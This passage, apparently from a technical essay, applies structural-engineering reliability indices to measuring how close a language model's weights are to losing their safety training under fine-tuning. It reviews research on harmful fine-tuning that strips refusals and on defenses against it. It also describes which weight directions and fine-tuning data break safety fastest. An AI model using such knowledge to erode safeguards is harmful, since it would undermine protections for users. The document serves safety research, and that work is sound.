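The first step gives 3.28, the same as Cornell's index for the logarithmic formula, because Cornell's index is the result of starting this search at the mean values and stopping after one step. That step ends at a resistance of 46.8 and a load of 37.6, where the beam can still carry the load, so the point has not yet reached the failure boundary.

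The search for the nearest failure point needs a differentiable limit-state function with a usable gradient, and a single dominant nearest point. Ditlevsen and Madsen assume that the function's slopes change continuously along the boundary and are never all zero there. A function that returns only "safe" or "failed" would not work, because it is flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps.

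Even a smooth function may have a gradient that takes too much computation or is too noisy to use. If g comes from a simulation, the simplest way to estimate the gradient is to change one input at a time, which takes an extra run for every input at every step. Robjanghvad and Youwai described each of their random soil slopes with 200 standard normal variables. They trained a neural network to stand in for the simulation, so that software could compute the gradient directly. For the slope they studied, the design-point method agreed with simulation down to failure probabilities of about 1 in 1,000.

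The search can also end at the wrong point. It looks only for a point where the line from the origin meets the boundary at a right angle, and a curved boundary can have several. The index is the distance to the nearest one, so engineers may have to repeat the search from many starting points. Sudret writes that industrial problems seldom have the single design point that the simplest methods assume.

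Das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António (2023) say in *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* that gradient-based searches often diverge when there are many variables, when the limit-state function is highly concave or when the simulated response is not smooth. Their alternative keeps a population of candidate directions, moves along each one until it meets the boundary and generates new candidates from the best. They had earlier checked it against 42 composite shell designs with known indices. The method needs no gradient but still has to evaluate g many times.

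### From a distance to a probability

The first-order reliability method (FORM) turns the index into a probability. It replaces the failure boundary with its tangent plane at the design point, which gives

P_F ≈ Φ(−β_HL)

This is exact for the beam, because its boundary is straight and its variables are normal. However, a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6 gives a negative load about once in 2,300 cases, so an engineer might prefer a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of Q is normal and Q is always positive. If the mean and standard deviation stay the same, transforming the load to a standard normal turns the boundary into a curve whose nearest point is at a distance of 3.34. FORM then gives a failure probability of about 1 in 2,400.

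Karl Breitung published a correction for curvature in 1984, which is the basis of the second-order reliability method (SORM):

P_F ≈ Φ(−β_HL) · ∏ (1 − β_HL κᵢ)^(−1/2)

Each κᵢ is a curvature of the boundary at the design point, and ∏ means the factors are multiplied together. A curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the origin, which brings more of the failure region close to it and raises the probability of failure. The beam's boundary has one curvature, about 0.082, so the correction factor is 1.17 and the probability rises to about 1 in 2,030. Direct numerical integration gives 1 in 2,000.

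The correction is small here, but with many variables it has many factors, and slight curvatures can add up to a very large error. Ditlevsen and Madsen's rule of thumb is that the distance is within about 5% of the curvature-corrected index if the curvatures add up to no more than a tenth of it. Breitung's formula is also an approximation. It improves as the design point moves farther away and fails if any β_HL κᵢ reaches 1.

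The choice of distribution had a much larger effect than the curvature. With the same means and standard deviations, the beam's failure probability is 1 in 9,200 if both variables are normal, 1 in 2,000 if only the load is lognormal, and 1 in 3,400 if both are. Ditlevsen and Madsen call this the tail-sensitivity problem. In their example, a sample of loads fits a normal and a lognormal distribution equally well, and two engineers use it to design a steel cable to the same index of 4.75. When the load's standard deviation is 30% of its mean, the engineer who picks the normal distribution designs a cable 37% weaker than the engineer who picks the lognormal.

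Errors in the limit-state function also have a larger relative effect on failure probabilities in the tail. Robjanghvad and Youwai found that a 3% scatter in a slope's computed factor of safety could double a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. A small failure probability is therefore much less certain than its digits imply, even when the search finds the correct design point.

### The generalized reliability index

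Two structures can have the same design point and very different failure probabilities. The Hasofer–Lind index does not register how the boundary bends away from that point, or whether there are other ways to fail at the same distance. In 1979 Ove Ditlevsen proposed an index that starts from the probability instead:

β_G = −Φ⁻¹(P_F)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The generalized index is the distance at which a flat boundary would produce the same failure probability. The beam with the lognormal load has a Hasofer–Lind index of 3.34 and a generalized index of 3.29, because its boundary bends slightly toward the origin at the sides.

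The generalized index and the Hasofer–Lind index differ more when a structure can fail in several ways. Ditlevsen and Madsen describe a steel truss with 13 bars, which fails if any bar yields. If the bars' strengths are independent and each bar has an index of 4.57, the truss is about 13 times as likely to fail as a single bar, which lowers its generalized index to 4.00. Its Hasofer–Lind index remains 4.57, because the nearest failure is 4.57 standard deviations away.

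Repeated loading has a similar effect. In another of their examples, a structure of uncertain but fixed strength has an index of 5 against a single random load. After 10,000 independent loads, its generalized index is about 2.9, while its Hasofer–Lind index is still 5. Similarly, if many users fine-tune copies of the same language model, the distance to the nearest unsafe weights stays the same, but the chance that at least one user reaches unsafe weights grows with the number of users.

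A published "reliability index" may be either the Hasofer–Lind index or the generalized index. According to OpenTURNS's *Reliability Index*, a documentation page for a statistical software package, the two are equal when the probability used to compute the generalized index comes from FORM. The generalized index adds information about the rest of the boundary only when that probability comes from another method, such as SORM or simulation.

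### Target indices in design codes

Design codes use the index to set safety targets. EN 1990, the European standard for the basis of structural design, recommends a minimum index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings such as homes and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. If the beam's load represents the largest load in 50 years, its index of 3.70 is slightly below the target, and raising its mean resistance from 60 to 61.1 kilonewtons would meet it.

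The target depends on the period it covers. The same probability spread over 50 independent years is about 1 in 690,000 per year, or an index of 4.7. An engineer who compared a one-year index with a 50-year target would badly overestimate the building's safety.

Most engineers never calculate an index for the beams they design. They use partial safety factors from the design code, which reduce the assumed strength and increase the assumed load. Code writers choose these factors so that typical designs have an index near the target, and they can use the design point to decide how much of the safety margin to assign to each factor. In the original example, the load at the design point is 1.62 times its mean, and the strength is its mean divided by 1.86. Multiplying 1.62 by 1.86 gives the overall safety factor of 3. Real codes usually apply the factors to a cautious estimate of strength or load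 instead of the mean.

One set of factors has to cover many different structures, so reliability varies from one structure to another. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, assessed structural members designed under the rules of 20 European countries. For the most common categories of imposed load, the members' reliability matched the recommended indices, but some national choices led to values below the target.

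Codes also need to standardize the distributions, because otherwise the two engineers with the steel cable could both claim to have met the target. The theory can't supply the target itself, and Ditlevsen and Madsen argue that the size of a safety margin has to be based on the profession's accumulated experience. Structural engineers have centuries of standing and collapsed buildings to learn from, whereas developers of language models have only a few years of fine-tuning results.

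### When equal probabilities hide different failures

A failure probability counts a slight overload and a total collapse as the same event. In *Beyond the Design Point* (2026), Broccardo and Royset argue that two structures with equal failure probabilities may therefore not be equally safe. They propose a buffered reliability index, which is lower when failures tend to be more severe.

To compute it, an engineer first finds a threshold for the margin such that all outcomes at or below the threshold have an average margin of exactly zero. The threshold is normally above zero, because some near misses have to balance out the failures. The probability of falling at or below it is the buffered failure probability P_B, and the index is

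β_B = −Φ⁻¹(P_B)

In the original example with two normal variables, the load exceeds the resistance by 2.6 kilonewtons on average when the beam fails. The threshold has to be about 2.75 kilonewtons to include enough near misses to balance these failures. The chance of a margin at or below that threshold is about 1 in 3,500, so the buffered index is 3.44, compared with an ordinary index of 3.70. If the failures were just as frequent but more severe, the threshold would have to rise to include more near misses, and the buffered index would fall.

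For a linear limit-state function with normal variables, Broccardo and Royset show that the buffered index is the solution of

φ(β_B) / Φ(−β_B) = β

where φ is the standard normal density and β is the ordinary index. In this case the ordinary index determines the buffered one, so the second number adds nothing. It can only change a ranking when the limit-state function is curved or the distributions have different tails.

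Their demonstration uses a beam much like the one above, with a lognormal resistance that also has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 9. They compare a lognormal load with an extreme-value load, whose distribution makes very large loads more likely. They chose the two loads to give the same failure probability, about 1 in 4,100, and therefore the same generalized index of 3.486. The buffered index is 3.208 for the lognormal load and 3.194 for the extreme-value load, so they rank the beam with the lognormal load as safer.

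The gap of 0.014 is real but very small, equivalent to a difference of about 5% in buffered probability. Switching between normal and lognormal distributions changed the first beam's failure probability by a factor of more than four, so an engineer would have to know the distributions unusually well to choose between two designs on a gap this small. The case for the new index would be stronger with structures whose failures differ more in severity.

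The buffered index also lacks the invariance that Hasofer and Lind introduced, because it depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign. Replacing R − Q with its cube leaves the beam's Hasofer–Lind index at 3.70 but lowers its buffered index from 3.44 to about 3.3, because cubing gives the deepest failures much more weight. Anyone who uses the buffered index must therefore choose a scale on which twice the shortfall is twice as bad. Kilonewtons of overload may be a reasonable choice for a beam, but a language model's attack success rate does not measure how much harm its replies could do.

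## How could a reliability index be defined for a language model's weights?

To define a Hasofer–Lind index for a language model, a developer has to decide what counts as failure, how to measure the size of an update, and how to find the smallest update that causes failure. If g is the limit-state function and C is the covariance matrix of the updates that the model is likely to undergo, the index is

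β = min √(δᵀ C⁻¹ δ) over all updates δ with g(θ₀ + δ) ≤ 0

Researchers have published most of the parts needed for a reliability index, but for other purposes. These parts include smooth measures of lost safety and matrices that describe how strongly a change to the weights in each direction affects a model's output. Researchers have not published a way to combine them into an index.

### What counts as failure?

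The obvious limit-state function is g(θ) = S(θ) − τ, the safety score minus the developer's threshold. This definition is easy to explain because developers already measure ASR, but it gives a search for the failure boundary almost no information about which way to change the weights. If the model always outputs the most probable next word, a tiny change to the weights usually changes none of its replies, so ASR stays the same and its gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues found flat basins when they scored models' written answers, but a smooth landscape when they scored the probabilities models gave to answers.

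ASR also depends on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues graded the same fine-tuned models with one judge for harmful content and another for compliance with the request, and the measured effect of fine-tuning differed between the two. Because judges can also label incoherent text as harmful, a search for the nearest point with a high ASR could stop at a model that is broken but not dangerous. One remedy is to count a point as a failure only if the model also keeps most of its general ability, as Hossain and colleagues did when they compared attacks.

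A smoother definition uses the safety loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a known safe reply. Let rᵢ be the rise in this loss on safety example i, and let m be the largest average rise that the developer will tolerate. The limit-state function is then

g(θ) = m − average of rᵢ

This function has a usable gradient. If it rises by 0.5, the safe reply becomes e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, times as probable as before.

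The loss is only a proxy for refusal, though. A model that refuses in different words is still safe but has a high loss on the reference reply. More worryingly, the loss can stay low when a model stops refusing. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of a refusal's first word from 99% to 1%, but once a refusal has begun, each later word is as probable as before. The model will now almost always start some other reply, yet the average loss over a 100-word refusal rises by only about 0.05 per word. Something similar happened when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples. It quickly learned to open with "Sure, here is", and its refusal rate fell sharply while its scores on other tests held up. A developer would therefore have to calibrate m against actual replies.

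### Limiting the share of damaged prompts

An average can also hide a small number of severe failures. If the safety loss rises by 10 on four prompts out of a hundred and stays the same on the rest, the average rise is 0.4, which is within a limit of 0.5. But on those four prompts, the safe reply becomes about 22,000 times less probable.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, address this problem with a chance constraint, which limits how often something may go wrong. They set a tolerated rise t for each prompt and a tolerated share q of prompts that may exceed it. Written as a limit-state function, their constraint is

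g(θ) = q − (share of safety prompts with rᵢ > t)

A developer could use the chance constraint, whose probability is over randomly drawn prompts, to define failure. They would still need a load model to estimate how likely failure is, because the failure probability in a reliability analysis is over randomly drawn weight updates.

They prove that a good average can hide many failures. Suppose the average rise must not exceed m, and a prompt fails if its rise exceeds t. For any t and q with q × t less than m, if a share q of the prompts has a rise slightly above t and the rest are unchanged, then the average rise is slightly above q × t, which can still be below m.

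The same arithmetic also gives a guarantee in the other direction. If no prompt improves, an average rise of at most q × t means that at most a share q of prompts can have a rise above t. But some real prompts do improve, and an ordinary average lets those improvements cancel damage to other prompts, so the guarantee can fail.

The share of damaged prompts changes in jumps, like ASR, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with an upper bound that has a gradient almost everywhere. For each prompt they compute

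max(1 + b(rᵢ − t), 0)

where b sets the steepness. This quantity is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever rᵢ exceeds t, so its average is at least as large as the true share. If the average is at most q, the true share must be too.

Their main experiments use t = 0.1, q = 0.05 and b = 10. With these numbers, 1 + b(rᵢ − t) simplifies to 10rᵢ, and the constraint becomes

average of max(rᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005

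So in practice they limited an average after all, one in which improvements count as zero. The limit, q × t, is very strict.

The choice of b matters even more for an index, because the unmodified model has to be on the safe side of the boundary. Every rᵢ is zero for that model, so the bound is max(1 − bt, 0). This is 0 when b is 10, but 0.9 when b is 1, a value that Entesari and Fazlyab also tried. With b = 1 and q = 0.05, the unmodified model would already count as failed. A training method can still push the model back toward the limit, but a distance to failure would be meaningless for a model that has already failed.

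During fine-tuning, they compute the gradient of this bound at every step. If the ordinary training step would raise the bound too quickly, they make the smallest correction that prevents this. Otherwise, they leave the step unchanged. They tested the method on three models, training each on 5,000 safe replies and then fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table gives their results when the other half were school mathematics problems. The figure for harmful replies is the share of 700 test prompts whose replies an automated judge flagged.

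| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Harmful replies | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| | Math accuracy | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Harmful replies | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| | Math accuracy | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful replies | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% |
| | Math accuracy | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

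The constraint kept harmful replies close to their starting level in all three models, but it prevented the smallest model from learning most of the mathematics it would otherwise have learned. It also kept harmful replies near the starting level on two easier tasks, classifying film reviews and news stories, where accuracy was never more than about five points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step took about twice as long.

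A relative definition of failure can miss that a model was already unsafe at the start. By this judge's count, the initial training on safe replies had made two of the models worse, raising harmful replies from 43.4% to 54.6% in the larger Qwen model and from 55.3% to 78.6% in Llama. A constraint on the rise in loss then preserved this poor level of safety. An index based on rᵢ would likewise measure the distance to further damage, so a developer who wanted an absolute standard would have to check the starting ASR separately.

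The results also don't show that controlling the share of damaged prompts is better than controlling average loss. None of the seven defenses in the main comparison limits average loss with the same correction step, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of correcting every step.

### Why raw distance means little

Once the developer has defined failure, the simplest measure of an update is its length. But two models that behave identically can be at very different distances from failure.

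*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes several ways to rewrite a transformer, the standard design for language models, without changing its output. In an attention layer, which determines how much each word draws on the others, the "query" and "key" weights affect the result only through their product, so multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Other pairs of weights have the same property, including the two add-on matrices in LoRA.

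A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how rescaling weights can change the distance to failure. Suppose its output is a × b, and it fails when the product drops to 0.5. From a = b = 1, the nearest failing point is about (0.71, 0.71), at a distance of 0.41. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the output is the same, but the model fails if b drops to 0.05, so the distance is only 0.05. If the load model is isotropic noise, which has the same standard deviation for every weight, this rescaling cuts the reliability index by a factor of about eight.

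Dividing each change by the size of the weight fixes this example, because both versions are then 0.41 from failure. VISAGE similarly scales its changes by the norm of each layer. But a layer's attention weights belong to many "heads", and Kim's rescaling can use a different factor for each head. If the query weights of one head become ten times larger, the norm of the whole layer grows, and VISAGE samples larger changes for all the other heads as well. Scaling by layer norms therefore removes only some of the arbitrariness.

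The imbalance in released models may be modest. Kim examined eight public models and could balance their paired weights with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Compressing a model can create a larger imbalance, because common compression tools rescale adjacent layers.

A covariance matrix of observed updates is a more principled unit. If updates scale with the weights, so that the part acting on b shrinks tenfold when b does, their covariance changes to match and the index stays the same. Updates from actual fine-tuning do not scale this way. In the two-weight model, the gradient of the product with respect to b is a, so the version with a = 10 has a gradient ten times larger for b and ten times smaller for a than the balanced version. One small step of gradient descent lowers its product about 50 times as much, so the rescaled model is easier to break with the same learning rate, even though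 it starts with the same behavior. A developer should therefore estimate the covariance from updates to the exact copy of the weights that users will receive, with the training method they will use.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that the kind of fine-tuning matters by moving the weights of Qwen2.5-7B equal distances along several directions. The direction of Qwen's official fine-tuning gave nearly the same flat basin as random noise. The basin was narrower and had steeper walls along the direction of training on Alpaca. Safety failed quickly along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, but mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not. Isotropic noise was therefore a fair load model for Qwen's official fine-tuning but a poor one for training on Alpaca or on harmful examples.

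Estimating a full covariance matrix is infeasible for a large model. For seven billion weights, the matrix has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take roughly 100 million terabytes to store at two bytes each. Estimating it would also need far more data than anyone has. Fifty fine-tuning runs vary in at most 49 directions around their average, so in every other direction the estimated variance is zero and the distance to failure is infinite.

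A workable compromise is to combine the observed updates with a small amount of isotropic noise:

C = σ²I + (1/k) Σ δⱼδⱼᵀ

where δ₁ to δₖ are updates from k fine-tuning runs and I is the identity matrix. This version measures spread around the starting weights. The usual covariance measures spread around the average update, in which case the developer should also measure distance from the average fine-tuned model. The value of σ needs care because it determines how far away every unobserved failure appears to be. Halving σ doubles the distance to a failure in a direction that none of the runs explored, although nothing about the model has changed.

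### The quadratic case

For small updates, the index has a simple formula. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show that the average rise in safety loss is approximately

½ δᵀ F δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute F, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of a reply, multiplies it by its own transpose, and averages over safety prompts and the model's replies to them. The result gives each direction a curvature. The higher the curvature, the more a small step in that direction changes the probabilities of the model's replies.

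The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that the starting model gives every safe reply exactly its ideal probability, so the safety loss is at a minimum and has zero slope there. The second is that the update is small enough to ignore terms of third order and above. Springer and colleagues call the first assumption idealized and say that weaker local conditions are enough for their main results.

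Suppose a model has only two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the tolerated rise m is 0.5. Along a direction with curvature λ, failure occurs when ½λδ² = m, so the boundary is at a distance of √(2m/λ). This distance is 0.1 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation of the updates in that direction gives the index along it.

| Load model | Standard deviation, sharp / flat | Index along sharp axis | Index along flat axis |
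|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | 0.02 / 0.02 | 5 | 50 |
| Uneven updates | 0.01 / 0.3 | 10 | 3.33 |

With isotropic noise, the nearest failure is in the sharp direction and the Hasofer–Lind index is 5. With the uneven updates, the nearest failure is in the flat direction and the index is 3.33. The model and its failure boundary are the same in both rows, but the most likely failure shifts to the less sensitive direction because fine-tuning moves the weights much farther that way.

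For any number of directions, the general formula is

β = √(2m / λ_max)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of C^½ F C^½, the curvature matrix after rescaling by the load. If the axes of C and F line up, as in the example, λ_max is simply the largest value of curvature times variance. The sharp direction has 100 × 0.02² = 0.04 under isotropic noise, and the flat direction has 1 × 0.3² = 0.09 under uneven updates.

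A quadratic loss is symmetric, so if δ causes failure then −δ does too. Each load model in the table therefore has two design points, and FORM, which uses only one of them, gives about half the true failure probability.

The Fisher matrix also handles rescaling correctly. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary sharpness, the sum of a loss function's curvatures in raw weight space. Rescaling two layers in opposite directions can make ordinary sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the model's output, but a measure based on the full Fisher matrix stays the same. Kim warns that diagonal approximations, which keep one number per weight and require much less computation, can change with how the weights are parameterized.

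The full Fisher matrix is as large as the covariance matrix, so Springer and colleagues worked on one weight matrix at a time. They randomly projected its gradients to a much smaller space and estimated the Fisher matrix there from 100 safe replies. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, which they take as evidence that safety is sensitive in only a few directions. But if each reply contributes one gradient, 100 replies can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many sensitive directions there are. The steep decline among the largest eigenvalues is still informative, but the absence of a long tail could simply be due to the small number of replies.

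A bigger limitation is that F describes the model only near its starting weights. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can begin at a right angle to the sensitive directions and then curve into them, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. Under their conditions, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time t. The safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. They proved this result but did not measure how strongly real training curves in this way, because the calculation required too much computation. Even so, the result is a good reason to estimate the load from finished fine-tuning runs instead of from their first few steps.

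### Finding the design point

A real model's safety loss is not exactly quadratic, so the developer has to search for the design point. The Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler algorithm needs only the value and gradient of g at each step, and in weight space its update can be written as

δₖ₊₁ = [∇g · δₖ − g] C∇g / (∇gᵀC∇g)

with g and ∇g computed at θ₀ + δₖ. The formula multiplies the gradient by C but never needs C⁻¹, which is a great saving. If C is isotropic noise plus 50 observed updates, the multiplication takes 50 dot products and a weighted sum. Storing the updates for a seven-billion-weight model takes about 700 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is inconvenient but feasible.

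Gradients are also much easier to compute for language models than for the soil slopes that Robjanghvad and Youwai studied, because backpropagation, which training already uses, computes the derivative for every weight at once. Backpropagation takes a few times as much computation as running the model, regardless of how many weights there are.

By a rough estimate, a search would take a manageable amount of compute. Suppose it takes ten steps and each step computes the gradient on 5,000 safety examples, the number that Entesari and Fazlyab used. The search would then make 50,000 passes, each through one example. One of their fine-tuning runs goes through 1,000 examples 20 times, or 20,000 passes, so the search would take about as much compute as two or three such runs. By contrast, checking an index of 3.33 by random sampling would require more than 200,000 altered models under Sudret's rule,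 and each would have to answer the whole list of harmful requests.

Ten steps may be optimistic. The two worked examples in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) took six and seven steps, but those are soil-engineering problems, not models with billions of variables. The quadratic case better shows what determines the number of steps. Each step multiplies δ by CF and then adjusts its length, so the search gradually turns toward the direction with the largest rescaled curvature. This is power iteration, a standard method for finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. In the example with uneven updates, a search that starts one standard deviation out along each axis reaches distances of 6.07, 3.94, 3.38 and 3.33. It settles quickly because the rescaled curvature is nine times larger in one direction than in the other. If many directions had similar values,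 it could take hundreds of steps.

In the quadratic case, the usual starting point, θ₀, doesn't work because the gradient of the safety loss is zero there and the formula divides by zero. In a real model the gradient at θ₀ is more likely to be small than exactly zero, so the first step would be enormous and might land where the model produces only gibberish. The developer would have to start from a point away from θ₀, such as a lightly fine-tuned model, and limit the length of each step.

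The search can also miss the nearest failure, because it relies on the limit-state function decreasing toward that point, as *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) notes. A sensible precaution is to run the search from several starting points with the smooth safety loss, then generate replies at each result and measure ASR. If the model still refuses harmful requests at a supposed design point, the smooth loss misplaces the failure boundary.

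Another way to reduce the computation is to search only among LoRA updates. LoRA trains under 1% as many parameters, so the search for a seven-billion-weight model would have at most 70 million variables. Bach and colleagues use LoRA in their curvature-aware restoration method. They measure an update by √(δᵀHδ), where H is the curvature of the loss on ordinary tasks, and approximate the inverse of H from a short history of steps and gradients. Their formula resembles the one for the index, but H describes how much an update harms useful skills, while C⁻¹ describes how unusual the update is. A LoRA search would miss failures that only full fine-tuning can reach.

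### Which directions are sensitive?

Identifying the dangerous directions in advance and measuring distance only along them would take less computation, but researchers disagree about whether this is possible.

*AsFT* defines the alignment direction as a model's weights after safety training minus its weights before. It compares how far three models can move along this direction and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning before they become unsafe.

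| Direction | Llama-2 | Qwen-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

The models tolerate between 13 and 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction as at a right angle to it. *AsFT* concludes that the safe region is a narrow corridor along that direction, and its training method penalizes sideways movement. In tests on Llama-2 with up to 20% harmful data, the penalty reduced the average share of harmful replies from 21.5% to 4.1% without lowering accuracy on a news classification task. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not have this benefit.

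The measurements show that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in a fragile direction, but not that every direction perpendicular to alignment is fragile. In such a large space, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to alignment, including the random ones along which Peng and colleagues' models tolerated large movements. The penalty therefore applies to almost all of an update, and part of its benefit may come simply from keeping the model near its starting weights. This is consistent with Entesari and Fazlyab's tests on the mathematics task, where *AsFT* kept harmful replies at about the starting level but left two of the three models slightly worse at mathematics than before.

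The alignment direction can't be safe both forward and backward, because moving backward along it leads to the model as it was before safety training, which lacks the refusals. *AsFT*'s measure records the largest safe movement of either sign, so it could miss a much closer failure on the other side. A search for the design point would have to cover movements of both signs.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether any set of directions is specific to safety. They took the main directions of the alignment difference in five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful replies. When they kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions, the mathematics update improved accuracy more and the harmful update did more harm than when they kept an equally large part in random directions.

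Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then tried to remove the harmful part by deleting the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy. The main directions of the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment difference. The researchers conclude that these are directions of general learning, in which any training has a large effect.

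Some of the effects were small. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept half of the directions of its mixed update, its harmfulness on a five-point scale was 1.69 with the alignment directions and 1.57 with random ones. Its accuracy was 65% with the alignment directions and 64% with random ones. The tests also cover only flat subspaces, so safety could still depend on a curved region or on combinations of directions that change during training.

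Bach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from a different measurement. They computed a model's loss on each of 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.995. For ordinary datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. They infer that safety occupies a distinct region that fine-tuning leaves mostly unchanged. A correlation is weak evidence for this, because it would be 1 even if fine-tuning lowered every loss by the same amount. Qwen 2.5 7B had a correlation of 0.994, but it gave harmful replies to about a quarter of requests after the same kind of fine-tuning.

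The disagreement matters a great deal for defenses that try to block harmful updates and let useful ones through. But an index depends on how quickly safety falls in each direction and how far fine-tuning is likely to move the weights that way, so it doesn't require directions that affect only safety. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, the most sensitive directions are also among the ones that ordinary training uses most. In the two-direction example, the standard deviation along the sharp axis would then be 0.3, and the boundary is only 0.1 away. The index would be 0.33, and about three in four updates would cross the boundary.

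## When do the two measures agree, and when do they diverge?

When the failure boundary is flat, a short formula converts a neighborhood average into the Hasofer–Lind index and back, so the two measures contain the same information. They diverge when the boundary curves, and in a space with billions of dimensions they can diverge so much that they rank models in opposite orders.

### Turning an average into an index

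Suppose a developer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, checks whether the altered model is safe, and repeats this many times. Each safe model counts as 1 and each failed model as 0. The average A is then the share of altered models that are safe, so

A = 1 − P_F

where P_F is the failure probability with the noise as the load model. The generalized reliability index is −Φ⁻¹(P_F), and because the normal distribution is symmetric, this equals

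β_G = Φ⁻¹(A)

An average of 0.9 corresponds to an index of 1.28, 0.99 to 2.33 and 0.999 to 3.09. In *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, Vořechovský (2022) also writes the failure probability as the average of a function that returns only 0 or 1, and points out that the definition uses no other information.

The conversion requires labeling each altered model as safe or failed, but published neighborhood averages use graded scores. If the average safety score is 90 and the failure threshold τ is 80, every altered model might score 90, so that none has failed. Or half might score 100 and half 80, so that half have failed and the index is zero. An average of 90 means that a random altered model refuses a random request 90% of the time, so it gives an index for that event, but not for model failure.

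VISAGE has no single equivalent index because it also averages results over load models with different noise levels. Gaussian noise in so many dimensions has a nearly fixed length, so moving α from 0 to 0.5 amounts to raising the noise level σ steadily from zero, apart from the layer-by-layer rescaling.

### Why a flat boundary makes them equal

To compare the two indices, measure updates in units of the noise, u = δ/σ, so that each coordinate of u is an independent standard normal variable. Suppose the model fails whenever

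αᵀu ≥ β

where α is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary and β is a positive number. The proof has two parts:

1. **Distance.** The product αᵀu is never greater than the length of u, so every failing update is at least β long. The update u = βα is exactly β long and lies on the boundary. The Hasofer–Lind index is therefore β.
2. **Average.** The product αᵀu is a weighted sum of independent standard normals, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is a standard normal variable too. The failure probability is the chance that it reaches β, which is Φ(−β). The generalized index is therefore also β.

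The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions. For example, suppose a model with seven billion weights has a flat failure boundary at a distance of 0.009, and σ is 0.003. Both indices are 3, and 99.87% of the altered models are safe. A typical noise vector is about 251 long, or 28,000 times the distance to the boundary, but that length is spread over seven billion directions, so the model moves only about 0.003 perpendicular to the boundary.

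The same proof works for a load model with any covariance matrix C, if u is defined as C^(−½)δ and the noise comes from that load model.

A curved boundary usually makes the two indices differ, and its shape determines which is larger. If the safe region is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two safe points is also safe, then it lies on one side of the tangent plane at the design point. Every point beyond the plane fails, and some points on the near side may fail too. The failure probability is therefore at least Φ(−β_HL), so the generalized index is at most the Hasofer–Lind index. The quadratic approximation to the safety loss always gives a convex safe region.

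If the failure region is convex instead, the inequality reverses. Suppose a model fails only when ten separate coordinates of u all exceed 1. The nearest failure is then √10, or about 3.16, standard deviations away. Random noise produces this combination about once in 100 million tries, which corresponds to a generalized index of 5.6, but someone who can choose the update needs to move only 3.16 standard deviations to cause a failure.

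### How fast the average can fall

If a developer knows the noise-averaged safety of the original model, how much of it can fine-tuning destroy? Chen and colleagues answer this with randomized smoothing, a technique that earlier researchers developed to protect classifiers from maliciously altered inputs. Chen and colleagues apply it to weights instead. Let A(θ) be the average safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, of models with Gaussian noise added to the weights θ. Then for any update δ,

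A(θ₀ + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(A(θ₀)) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides turns the theorem into a statement about reliability indices:

β_G(θ₀ + δ) ≥ β_G(θ₀) − ‖δ‖/σ

The generalized index falls by at most one for each noise standard deviation that the weights move. This holds for every dataset, training method and direction of movement.

A flat boundary sets this limit. Noise around θ₀ and noise around θ₀ + δ form two identical Gaussian clouds with different centers. Among all failure regions with a given probability in the first cloud, the worst is the one with the highest probability in the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that region consists of the points where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. This relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything beyond a plane perpendicular to δ. Moving straight toward a flat boundary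 lowers the index by exactly ‖δ‖/σ, and no other boundary can lower it by more.

### What the guarantee is worth for Qwen2.5-7B

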